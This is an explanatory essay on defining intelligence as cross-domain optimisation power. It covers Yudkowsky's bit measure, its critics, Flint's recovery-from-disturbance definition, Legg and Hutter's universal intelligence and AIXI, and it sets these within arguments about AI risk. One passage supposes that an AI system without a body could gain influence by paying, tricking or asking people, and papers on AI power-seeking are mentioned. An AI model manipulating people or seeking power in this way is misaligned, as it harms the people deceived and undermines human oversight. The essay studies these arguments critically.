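# Intelligence as cross-domain optimisation power, and its place in arguments about AI risk

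## What the claim says and where it comes from

Several influential accounts of the risks of artificial intelligence define intelligence as a system's ability to bring about chosen outcomes efficiently and in many kinds of situation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies these risks, summarised this as "efficient cross-domain optimization" in a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. He and others conclude from this definition that a machine that finds patterns and plans well enough could gain great influence over the world, even if it began with no body, wealth or weapons.

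In his 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky answers the common objection that a computer program has no hands, money or army. He describes early humans as they might have looked to an observer who knew only claws, shells and venom. They were soft animals whose fingers were too weak to break a tree and far too big to rearrange DNA, and whose bodies could not produce enough heat to melt metal. The observer would have ruled out steel, aircraft and genetic engineering, but humans used their intelligence to develop all three. Yudkowsky adds that they got guns and money the same way.

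The story is a good reply to anyone who thinks that power must be there at the start, but a weaker one to someone who thinks a body must be, because the humans in it had fingers. They also had a very long time and many other humans around them.

### The basic terms

A program that runs the heater and vents of a greenhouse is an example of an agent. Its environment is everything outside it that it exchanges signals with, which here means the heater, the vents, the air and the weather. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) call the outgoing signals actions and the incoming ones perceptions. The agent also needs a goal, such as keeping the air at 21 degrees. Legg and Hutter do not assume that an agent can understand an instruction, so they convey the goal through rewards, much as a trainer guides an animal with food.

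A preference ordering is a ranking of possible outcomes from worst to best. For the greenhouse, 21 degrees ranks above 18, and 18 above 5. The ranking doesn't show how much worse 5 is than 18. That requires a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

An optimisation process is anything that reliably pushes events towards outcomes ranked high in some ordering. The greenhouse program is a weak example, because it runs the heater for longer if somebody leaves the door open on a cold night. Natural selection is also an optimisation process, though it involves no mind. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) treats the label as useful when knowing a system's goal helps us predict its behaviour better than knowing its inner workings does. An opponent of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could predict that it would win but not which moves it would make. Predicting where the balls on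 a billiard table will stop, by contrast, requires following every collision.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that if a system might have any preferences, then any behaviour can count as optimising something. Yudkowsky answered that a claim about preferences has to make some outcomes more surprising than others in advance. That seems right, though it means that calling something an optimiser is already a hypothesis that could turn out to be false.

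### The argument in six steps

Yudkowsky's writings spread the argument over nearly two decades. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Intelligence is something a system does, whatever the system is made of.
2. What it does is predict, which means assigning high probability in advance to what is then observed, and steer, which means choosing actions that bring about a chosen outcome.
3. This ability can be general: a single system can have it in many kinds of problem, including kinds that nobody built or trained it for.
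4. Greater general ability brings greater influence over events.
5. A system need not hold a body or a fortune at the start, because it can acquire what it needs or get the use of what others have.
6. People should therefore judge the risk from an AI system mainly by its capability and its goals.

The case for the opening step rests on a comparison with engines. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make it in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A physicist explaining what an engine is might give a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel as examples, and a rock as a counterexample. The physicist could then define an engine as something that turns other kinds of energy into motion. This definition doesn't depend on an engine's parts, because a rocket and a hamster's muscles have almost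 none in common. Yudkowsky and Soares treat intelligence the same way. The stock market predicts short-term share prices and the chess program Stockfish steers on a chessboard, but neither resembles the other or a brain.

This means that calling a machine "not really intelligent" is no comfort if it carries out a plan that kills everybody, as Yudkowsky had already pointed out in *Optimization*. But the comparison with engines goes no further than that. Knowing what an engine is does not tell us how powerful one can be, or whether one design could do the job of all the rest. Most engines are rather specialised.

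The distinction between prediction and steering matters later in the argument because the two behave differently as a system improves. Systems that predict the same events well tend to agree, because accurate predictions have to match the same facts, but systems that steer well can pursue different outcomes. Two greenhouse programs with identical forecasts may keep the air dry for tomatoes or damp for mushrooms, and their skill doesn't determine which. This is why the conclusion refers to goals as well as capability.

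The human species is the evidence that intelligence can be general. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale goes miles below the surface, but humans have built machines that take them faster and deeper than either. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* that human ancestors faced no selection for flight or deep water. So general ability exists in at least one case, but it may not be a single quantity that a machine could simply have more of. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, accept that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but argue that any way of reducing it to one quantity would be arbitrary. They expect AI systems to be far above humans at some things and below them at others. If they are right, the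 phrase "greater general ability" is incomplete, and one has to ask which abilities a given route to influence would need.

If intelligence just means success at getting preferred outcomes in the world, then more intelligence brings more influence by definition, and the step from ability to influence is empty. Hanson raised this problem in 2008 in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, writing that it was not yet clear what separated the proposed measure from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw optimisation power in any one domain. His fuller definition is based on how well a system uses its resources across many domains. Under that definition, the step is a substantive claim that could be false, because an agent might use its resources very well but have too few to gain much influence.

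Capability alone does not imply risk. Yudkowsky's premise about goals was that AI systems would not automatically be nice. In a 2016 reply on Econlib, an economics site, the writer called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is automatically nice, humanity included. The writer argued that the conclusion needs a stronger premise, that AI systems have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. The writer found even that plausible, but only because governments would build such systems on purpose, and thought it no more frightening than the un-nice governments that already exist. Even if the writer is wrong to be so calm, the argument still needs a premise about which goals AI systems are likely to have, and no definition of intelligence supplies it.

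### Where the definition comes from

Two lines of work, at first separate, led to the functional definition. One began with a survey by Legg and Hutter (2007), *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, which gathered some 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, thought the core of intelligence was judgement, or good sense, while Lewis Terman thought it was abstract thinking and Edwin Boring said that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter looked for recurring features and found that intelligence usually belongs to an agent dealing with an environment, has to do with success at some objective, and depends on adapting to different objectives and environments. They combined these into one definition: "Intelligence measures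 an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Later the same year, in *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter turned their one-sentence definition into a formula that scores an agent across all computable environments. They explained that the definition doesn't list faculties such as reasoning, planning and learning because they treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities help an agent succeed, including any that humans lack. Defining intelligence by a single ingredient tends to fail. For example, one psychologist proposed in 1921 that intelligence is the possession of knowledge, but a library might count as intelligent under that definition.

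MIRI slightly overstated the agreement among experts when it later reported that Legg and Hutter had found definitions converging on theirs. In *Universal Intelligence*, they drew the common features from ten definitions they had picked because, in their view, these took a similar perspective. They then argued that most of the others were compatible. Some of the others differ more. For example, a definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity" may rank a young child above an adult who can do far more, and Legg and Hutter themselves call this a fundamental point of divergence.

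The other line is Yudkowsky's. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) warns readers that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate than "Artificial Intelligence". The 2007 essay gives a reason for his unease with the usual term. Many people who hear the word "intelligence" think of book learning, or of a chess grandmaster who cannot get a date, and so underrate what intelligence can do. In a series of blog posts in autumn 2008, he set out the alternative and proposed measuring optimisation by how small a share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved. One of the October posts, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, connected the two lines by going through Legg's catalogue. It dismissed the entries from dictionaries and psychologists as "mere black boxes containing human parts" and singled out several from AI researchers, including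 Legg and Hutter's.

In MIRI's 2013 piece *What is Intelligence?*, Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, called Legg and Hutter's idea the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. He proposed dividing optimisation power by resources used, because if two agents can shape the world equally well, the one that needs far fewer resources seems more intelligent. He acknowledged that this definition was imprecise, but defended it by pointing out that engineers had improved self-driving cars for decades without agreeing on what counted as one.

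Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger readership, with a slightly different definition. By intelligence Bostrom meant something like skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. This describes a kind of thinking, whereas Muehlhauser's definition describes success in the world, and the difference matters for the trap in step 4. Bostrom's definition leaves open how much power the thinking brings. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 definition is close to Bostrom's and divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. "Words are just words," they write, and readers may define intelligence differently in other contexts.

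The choice of a definition settles very little. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows a point from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that when a scientist replaces a vague everyday concept with a sharper one, we can't sensibly ask whether the replacement is right or wrong, only whether it is satisfactory. His tests were likeness to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. His example was the fish, since zoologists adopted a concept that excludes whales because it served zoology better. But a zoologist does not learn how deep whales can dive by deciding that they are not fish. Similarly, someone can adopt the functional definition because it is exact and fruitful, and still have no evidence that machines will become general, or that general machines will become powerful.

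Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point from the opposite side in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* A forest fire burns people who know no chemistry, so the lack of a precise definition protects nobody. That is true, but defining fire precisely would not show that the forest is burning. Each step of the argument that makes a claim about the world needs its own support.

### Three claims about bodies

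The objection about hands runs together three claims, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

Some people hold that a system needs a body to be intelligent, a view Chen attributes to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Matthew Crawford, in *Physical intelligence*, gives a version that draws on phenomenology, a twentieth-century school of philosophy that rejected Descartes's division of mind from body. Crawford argues that a creature's way of moving and the actions open to it shape how it perceives the world, and that it cares how things turn out. The functional definition excludes this view because Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would cover chatbots and prediction programs, but choosing a definition doesn't refute Crawford. The question that matters for risk is whether a system without the kind of understanding he describes would predict and steer worse, and by how much.

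A second group says that a system needs a body to become intelligent. The Farsight article *embodying artificial intelligence* objects that language models learn from patterns in text that have no connection to a tangible world. A body would let an AI system generate its own data and learn from its own mistakes. This is a claim about learning, so experiments can provide evidence on whether a body is necessary or just one convenient source of data among several.

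Another claim is that a system needs a body to act. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a safety organisation for robotics, write that digital intelligence "acts on the physical world only through human hands". Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this description without being reassured by it. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* they observe that a program with access to users or the internet can pay people, trick them or just ask them, and that crime bosses have run their empires from prison. How much a system can do through people depends on the task and on what people will agree to.

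Being able to act through people is also different from being able to survive without them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could keep themselves going if every human died. Cotra thinks that point is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never come. Even if Lee is right, an AI system that relied on people for its electricity and chips could still do a great deal through them.

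## Measuring optimisation in bits

An optimisation process pushes events towards outcomes that rank high in some ordering, and some processes push harder than others. In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed measuring how hard a process pushes by how small a target it hits, first in *Optimization* and then more fully in *Measuring Optimization Power*.

Suppose a greenhouse has ten vents, each open or shut. That makes 1,024 possible settings, and each produces a slightly different temperature. The grower wants 21 degrees, so settings that come closer to that temperature rank higher. The control program picks the fourth best. Yudkowsky's calculation then has four steps.

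1. Rank the 1,024 outcomes from worst to best.
2. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. There are four, because the achieved outcome counts too.
3. Divide by the total. Four out of 1,024 is 1/256.
4. Take minus the logarithm to base 2. Since 256 is 2 to the power of 8, the answer is 8.

The program has exerted 8 bits of optimisation power. As a formula:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

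Each additional bit halves the size of the target. The worst setting scores 0 bits and the best scores 10. A score of 20 bits means a target of about one in a million. Yudkowsky used logarithms because the raw fractions soon become extremely small. For example, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to match a play by Shakespeare.

Logarithms also let scores for unrelated problems be added. A process that lands in the best quarter of outcomes in one problem (2 bits) and the best eighth in an unrelated one (3 bits) has hit 1/32 of the combinations, which is 5 bits. Yudkowsky noticed that adding scores this way can seem odd. Deep Blue has to optimise every game afresh, so its total grows with each game, but its programmers wrote it only once, and people tend to be impressed by the writing of the program rather than by each game.

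### Luck and brute force

The greenhouse program could have scored its 8 bits without thinking. A random vent setting would do as well once in 256 attempts. A device with little more than a thermometer and a memory could try 1,024 random settings and keep the best. It would find the best possible setting about 63 per cent of the time and average about 9.5 bits. If it instead tried each of the 1,024 possible settings in turn, it would score the full 10 bits, 2 more than the program.

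One reader of *Optimization* objected that if the measure ignores time and resources, exhaustive search, which tries every option, will usually score highest. The same complaint came up under Stuart Armstrong's post *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), where the reply was that time counts indirectly. If somebody will smash an AI system in a year unless it produces something, it gets no credit for a search that would take a century. This works only if the search would miss a deadline, and the greenhouse device might finish in an afternoon. Yudkowsky's remedy is to divide the score by the resources used, which turns it into a measure of efficiency.

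He also treated the score as evidence of optimisation. The score measures how surprising the outcome would be if nothing had been optimising, so a high score should make an observer suspect that something was. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared this to a familiar mistake with p-values. If we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that no optimiser was at work, even though chance alone would produce something that good only once in 1,024 times. The commenter is right, because the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the outcome would be with an optimiser as well as without one, and the score measures only how likely it would be without one.

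### Possible outcomes and the baseline

The total in step 3 depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities, so the score can change even when nothing in the greenhouse does. Suppose the grower starts recording whether condensation forms on the left wall or the right, but only for the 1,020 worse settings. Each of those outcomes becomes two, which brings the total to 2,044. The fourth-best setting is now among the top 4 of 2,044 and scores about 9 bits instead of 8. If the grower splits the four good outcomes instead, the score falls to about 7.

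Armstrong gave a purer example in June 2012, building on a commenter's point. A machine must print a whole number, with smaller numbers ranked as better, so it prints 0. If it can print up to ten digits, it scores about 33 bits. If it can print up to twenty, it scores about 66 bits for the same easy decision, because there are more large numbers it could have printed instead.

We can fix this by giving each outcome a probability and adding up the probabilities instead of counting outcomes. Splitting an outcome in two then has no effect if each half gets half the probability. Yudkowsky takes these probabilities to describe what would have happened "in the absence of optimization". If old springs would have moved the vents into one of the best four settings half the time without the program, the program's achievement counts as 1 bit of optimisation.

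Measuring optimisation requires a baseline for what would have happened anyway, which can be hard to specify. In Yudkowsky's example, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport can't predict the turns but can predict the arrival, which looks like optimisation. Scoring it would require a baseline in which the friend turns at random at each junction. A critic later objected to this baseline because the visitor expects the friend to reach the airport by one route or another. To use it, the visitor has to remove the friend's competence while keeping the car and the roads, and so has to know where the optimiser is before measuring it.

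People also use different baselines without noticing. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans often give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it. He thought this was one reason people said AI had made no progress. They were measuring machines against a competent person, whereas the formula in its simplest form measures them against random noise.

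A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which mattmacdermott posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, called finding the right default "the entire problem, basically". The commenter imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the measure gives a vastly higher score for the first. A default that made both results equally likely would narrow the gap, but only by assuming that the buttons are there.

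The ranking of outcomes raises a similar problem, because observers usually have to infer it from behaviour. Thirty coin flips produce some random-looking string. If we assume a mind wanted exactly that string, it hit one outcome in about a billion and scores 30 bits, but we could say the same of any string. Yudkowsky's test is whether naming the goal shortens the whole description of what happened. Naming the string as the goal doesn't shorten it, because specifying the string takes 30 bits. Thirty heads in a row are easy to describe, but "this coin always lands heads" describes them equally well without mentioning a goal.

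### Rank without value

Armstrong's first objection was that bits measure how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. An AI system's solution might score ten thousand bits higher than the human one yet be only slightly better, and he saw no reason to fear such a system. For example, the fourth-best vent setting scores 8 bits whether it leaves the air a tenth of a degree or ten degrees too warm.

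One reply in the comments was that the fault may lie in the problem being solved. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit of optimisation gets nearly all the available value, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. This defends the measure as a description of search, but it also means that we cannot infer from a large number of bits that a system will make a large difference.

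The bit formula measures how hard a solution is to find by chance, which may be very different from how hard it is to find by reasoning. Another commenter illustrated this by comparing subtraction with satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case of satisfiability. Yet if the two problems are set up so that a random answer is equally likely to be correct in each, a pocket calculator doing subtraction scores as many bits as a machine that can solve every case of satisfiability efficiently.

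The score also depends on a system's position and ambitions. Armstrong observed that a stupid king outscores a clever peasant. This is close to Hanson's objection about wealth, though Armstrong was content for the measure to reflect actual power. He was less happy that a system that wants to write a brilliant sonnet scores higher than an otherwise identical system that wants to write it in the Andromeda galaxy. The second system scores lower because it will fail, but it is plausibly more dangerous, given what it might do to get there.

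The measure also has trouble with uncertain results. Armstrong considered eight equally likely outcomes with utilities from 0 to 7. The best is worth 3 bits, the second best 2 bits and the fourth best 1 bit. Suppose an action gives an even chance of the best or the fourth best. The obvious score is the average, 2 bits, which is the same as for getting the second best with certainty. If the utility of the best outcome is raised to ten trillion, the gamble becomes enormously better than the certain outcome, but both still score 2 bits because the ranking of outcomes hasn't changed.

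Yudkowsky had seen that rankings were not enough here. In *Optimization* he suggested using a utility function and counting the possible plans with an expected utility at least as high as that of the chosen plan. This separates the gamble from the sure thing, but it requires a list of all possible plans, which again raises the question of how finely to divide the list.

### The search for a better formula

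*Towards Measures of Optimisation* took Claude Shannon's theory of information as its model. Shannon turned a vague idea into a quantity measurable in bits across many settings, and the essay explored whether the same was possible for optimisation. It replaced counting with a default probability distribution and then tried to include utilities.

Its first attempt asks what share of the default expected utility, measured upwards from the worst outcome, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The aim was to give more credit for coming second out of three when second is nearly as good as first. The formula fails at this. Because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, coming second out of three always scores zero. The essay rejected the formula for another reason, its sensitivity to the worst outcome, even one that can never occur. Take three equally likely outcomes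 with utilities 0, 9 and 10. The best scores about 0.93 bits. Add an impossible outcome with a utility of minus one million, and the best scores about 1.58 bits. (The essay claims that such additions can push the score as low as one likes. They actually push it towards Yudkowsky's original figure, but an impossible outcome should not affect it at all.)

The other candidate came from John Wentworth, who showed how to convert a utility function into a probability distribution, so that maximising expected utility becomes the same task as minimising the expected number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a suitable code. But each bit saved is exactly one extra unit of expected utility, and the size of that unit is arbitrary. Multiplying all utilities by ten also multiplies the bits saved by ten, without changing any decision.

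A sequel in August 2023 listed six formal demands on a measure that compares an action with a default:

- Small changes in probabilities or utilities should never make the score jump.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number should leave it unchanged.
- Adding the same amount to all utilities should leave it unchanged.
- An action that leaves expected utility where it was should score zero.
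- An action with higher expected utility should score higher.
- A random choice between two actions should score the weighted average of their scores.

A seventh, informal demand was that the measure be "interesting and not weird". The sequel proved that any measure meeting the first six is just expected utility, shifted so that the default is zero and multiplied by some factor. One such measure divides the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes, but this adds nothing to what expected utility already provides. The six demands are compatible with each other but conflict with the seventh. The sequel called this result moderately strong evidence, since a subtler choice of factor might still produce something useful.

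Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six. One of the sequel's examples has three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4. Guaranteeing the middle outcome gives an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An even gamble between the worst and the best gives an expected utility of only 2 but averages 0.79 bits, so the measure ranks the worse action higher. Alex Altair, another researcher, would answer that optimisation only concerns movement up an ordering, so demands about utility do not apply. That is consistent, but it leaves the measure unable to score most real decisions, which involve risk.

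Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the demand about averages. His version measures how far an action shifts the default probabilities, but counts only the smallest shift that would have done at least as well, so wasted effort adds nothing to the score. If a good and a bad result are equally likely by default, raising the chance of the good one to 75 per cent scores about 0.21 bits, and raising it to 99 per cent scores about 2.33. Making it certain gives an infinite score, whereas Yudkowsky's formula gives 1 bit. The proposal meets the other five demands, but whether it counts as "not weird" is debatable.

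### Recovery from disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint instead defined an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way. His simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess step by step. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct the error and the program still reaches the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such a change.

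A team building a house behaves similarly. If somebody removes a wall at night, the builders put it back. Billiard balls are not an optimising system, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it. A ball in a valley is a weak optimising system, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. If the system also includes a robot designed to move the ball to the bottom, it can cope with a barrier across the slope too.

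Yudkowsky had already written that talk of goals is most useful when we can disturb a system and still predict where it will end up. Flint made this the definition of an optimising system. The definition handles Daniel Filan's counterexample to accounts like Yudkowsky's, a bottle cap that keeps water molecules in a bottle. If each molecule would otherwise be as likely to be outside as inside, the cap scores one bit per molecule, which is an astronomical total. Flint does not count the capped bottle as an optimising system, because the water starts in the target configuration and a molecule moved outside has no tendency to return.

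Flint also dropped the assumption that one part of a system optimises another. This division works for a robot moving a vase, but no single part of a tree controls its growth. Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimiser for making money, since the person would earn nothing without it. Flint thought this question was as confused as asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

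Flint's definition has drawbacks too. He proposed describing systems by how many kinds of disturbance they survive, and how large, but this doesn't produce a single score. The definition also requires a process that unfolds over time, so a program that solves an equation in one step is hard to classify, even though it reaches the same answer as one that works step by step. Critics have pointed out that the definition is broad enough to include a spreading infection or runaway global warming, and that an agent differs from these in its ability to learn which world it is in and steer accordingly.

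### Formal work from 2025 and 2026

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) treats an optimiser as a mathematical rule. The rule takes a starting probability distribution over states of the world, a value for each state and a number *k* for optimising power, and returns a new distribution. When *k* is zero, the distribution stays the same. As *k* rises, the expected value never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability moves to states with values close to the maximum.

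One such rule, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies each state's starting probability by *e* to the power of *k* times its value, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The paper describes a railway junction with four possible states, which the humans value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. If all four start equally likely, *k* = 1 raises the chance of the best state to about 35 per cent and lowers the chance of a crash to about 14 per cent. At *k* = 10, the figures are about 88 per cent and 0.01 per cent.

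This definition uses both probabilities and values without difficulty, but *k* can't be used to compare optimisation power across different value scales or types of optimiser. Under the Boltzmann rule, multiplying all the values by ten has the same effect as multiplying *k* by ten. Another optimiser that fits the definition goes directly to the best state for any *k* above zero, so it achieves more with a tiny *k* than the Boltzmann rule does with a huge one. The paper is about what happens as *k* grows without limit, so it doesn't need these comparisons.

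Other recent papers measure what an agent could bring about instead of what it did. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says that an agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about all the same probability distributions over outcomes and some extra ones. A grower with ten working vents has more power in this sense than one whose tenth vent is stuck, even if neither uses the vents. Luck doesn't affect the comparison, but many pairs of situations can't be compared because each allows some distribution that the other doesn't.

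*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an AI system that can act only by advising a person. The paper requires a measure of power to reflect the ability to change outcomes, not how good the available outcomes already are. An adviser whose messages have no effect must score exactly zero, and one the person always obeys must score the same as if it acted directly. The bit formula can't guarantee this because, unless the baseline already accounts for the difference, a good outcome earns the same score whether or not the advice caused it.

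The vocabulary remains unsettled. Dovetail Research, the group behind the paper by Cross and colleagues, uses "optimization power" to mean optimisation per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. This definition, given on its page *Optimization*, differs from the one in Yudkowsky's post of the same title. Another of its pages, *Defining optimization*, lists finding an exact definition of optimisation among the group's core research problems.

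### An ideal standard

Yudkowsky called the measure a "gold standard", like updating one's beliefs over every possible hypothesis or choosing the action with exactly the highest expected utility. He never claimed that people could calculate these scores for most real problems. Nobody can do the other two things outside small, formal settings either, but people try to approximate them with practical methods.

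This is a fair answer to the complaint that the score is hard to compute. It also helps a little with the baseline, because ideal belief updating needs starting probabilities that someone has to choose too. It is a weaker answer to the three-outcome gamble, where the average score favours the worse action even though we know every probability and utility.

Comparisons therefore make sense only when both sides share the same outcomes, ranking and baseline. Two greenhouse programs can meet that condition, and so can two chess programs playing the same opponents, but a program's score of eight bits in a greenhouse doesn't indicate how well it would play chess. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) objected that the definition could not help anyone identify the pace of AI development. The condition explains why, since AI systems keep moving into new kinds of problem, each with its own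 outcomes to count.

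## Measuring success across all environments

A score in bits measures performance on a single problem, but the argument about AI risk concerns ability across many kinds of problem. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up how well an agent would do in every environment that a computer program could describe, giving more weight to simple environments than to complicated ones. The total is the agent's universal intelligence.

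### The formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a program can compute and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
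- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ is the agent's score.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a guessing game. In each round, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, guessing one head wins half the time, while guessing none or two wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and switches guesses.

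Comparing agents by their total reward requires deciding how much later rewards should count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter did not want to choose a discount rate, so they admitted only environments whose rewards have a limited total. The way rewards shrink over time is then part of each environment's definition.

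K is known as Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it with a loop. For a trillion random digits, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the digits themselves. The length of the shortest program depends on which computer runs it, so the definition has to specify one, called the reference machine. It must be a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

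Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. The weights have to be unequal because equal weights for infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Simpler environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the next. Legg and Hutter regard 10 as the intelligent answer and wanted a measure that rewards agents, on average, for giving it.

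The average matters because the intelligent choice can be the wrong one in a single case. In another of their examples, a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying yes wins the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has noticed the pattern and says yes, and the questioner shoots them. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

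Some agents can be ranked without any calculation. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess takes a fairly long description and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments. A longer memory and the ability to plan two steps ahead would raise its score further. Legg and Hutter were much less sure about humans. Because a large part of the human brain is specialised for processing human sensory input, they wondered whether people would score very far above some learning algorithms.

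### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the best possible agent, which he called AIXI, in 2000. It repeats the same cycle for as long as it runs:

1. Treat every computable environment as a hypothesis, with simpler ones starting out more probable.
2. After each observation and reward, raise the probability of the environments that predicted it well and lower the probability of the rest.
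3. Consider every possible course of future actions and responses, and work out the expected reward.
4. Take the first action of the best plan.

AIXI predicts in the first half of the cycle and steers in the second. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because an unfamiliar action is worth trying whenever the information it reveals is likely to bring enough reward later. AIXI is claimed to be the best agent because no other has a higher weighted average across all environments. It can still lose in particular environments, and a program written for chess would beat it at chess until AIXI had learned the game.

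Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because both depend on K, which cannot be computed. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones, but some of those run for ever without producing an answer, and there is no general method for identifying which. Even if we knew K, working through every possible future would take far too long.

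Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test. They compare it with the definition of a random sequence as one that has no regularities. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but if mathematicians defined randomness as passing some fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good answer to the objection that nobody can compute their definition, but it doesn't answer the objection that the definition gives different results depending on the arbitrary choice of reference machine.

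### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Suppose there are only three environments: a greenhouse, a card game and a maze. On one reference machine, their shortest descriptions are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. A specialist program scores a perfect 1 in the greenhouse and 0 in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.6 in all three. On another machine, the card game and the maze each take one more bit to describe.

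| | Greenhouse | Card game | Maze | Specialist's total | Generalist's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1 bit, weight 0.5 | 2 bits, weight 0.25 | 3 bits, weight 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.525 |
| Second machine | 1 bit, weight 0.5 | 3 bits, weight 0.125 | 4 bits, weight 0.0625 | 0.50 | about 0.41 |

The order reverses, although neither program has changed and neither has become any better or worse at anything.

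Any universal machine can run another's programs if it first loads an interpreter, so switching machines lengthens a description by at most the length of the interpreter. This limit is enough for pure prediction, because the choice of machine changes an ideal predictor's total number of mistakes only by a constant. It is less helpful for the intelligence score, because each bit of difference in length changes an environment's weight by a factor of two. The toy case needed only one bit, but a 100-bit interpreter could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2 to the power of 100, which is about a million trillion trillion.

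Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. For AIXI built on an ordinary reference machine, one can define an environment in which its first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. Some other reference machine gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight. Under that machine's weighting, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

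Leike and Hutter also showed that the wrong machine can make AIXI itself behave stupidly. Suppose the starting probabilities strongly favour a world that works normally as long as nobody opens the greenhouse vents, but gives zero reward for ever once somebody does. While AIXI leaves the vents alone, this world produces exactly the same observations as the ordinary one, so AIXI never sees evidence against it. AIXI could find out only by opening a vent, which it will not risk unless it expects almost no reward anyway. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The same construction can make AIXI follow any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, however poor. Since AIXI always has the top score on its own machine, choosing the right machine can bring any such rule, even doing nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score.

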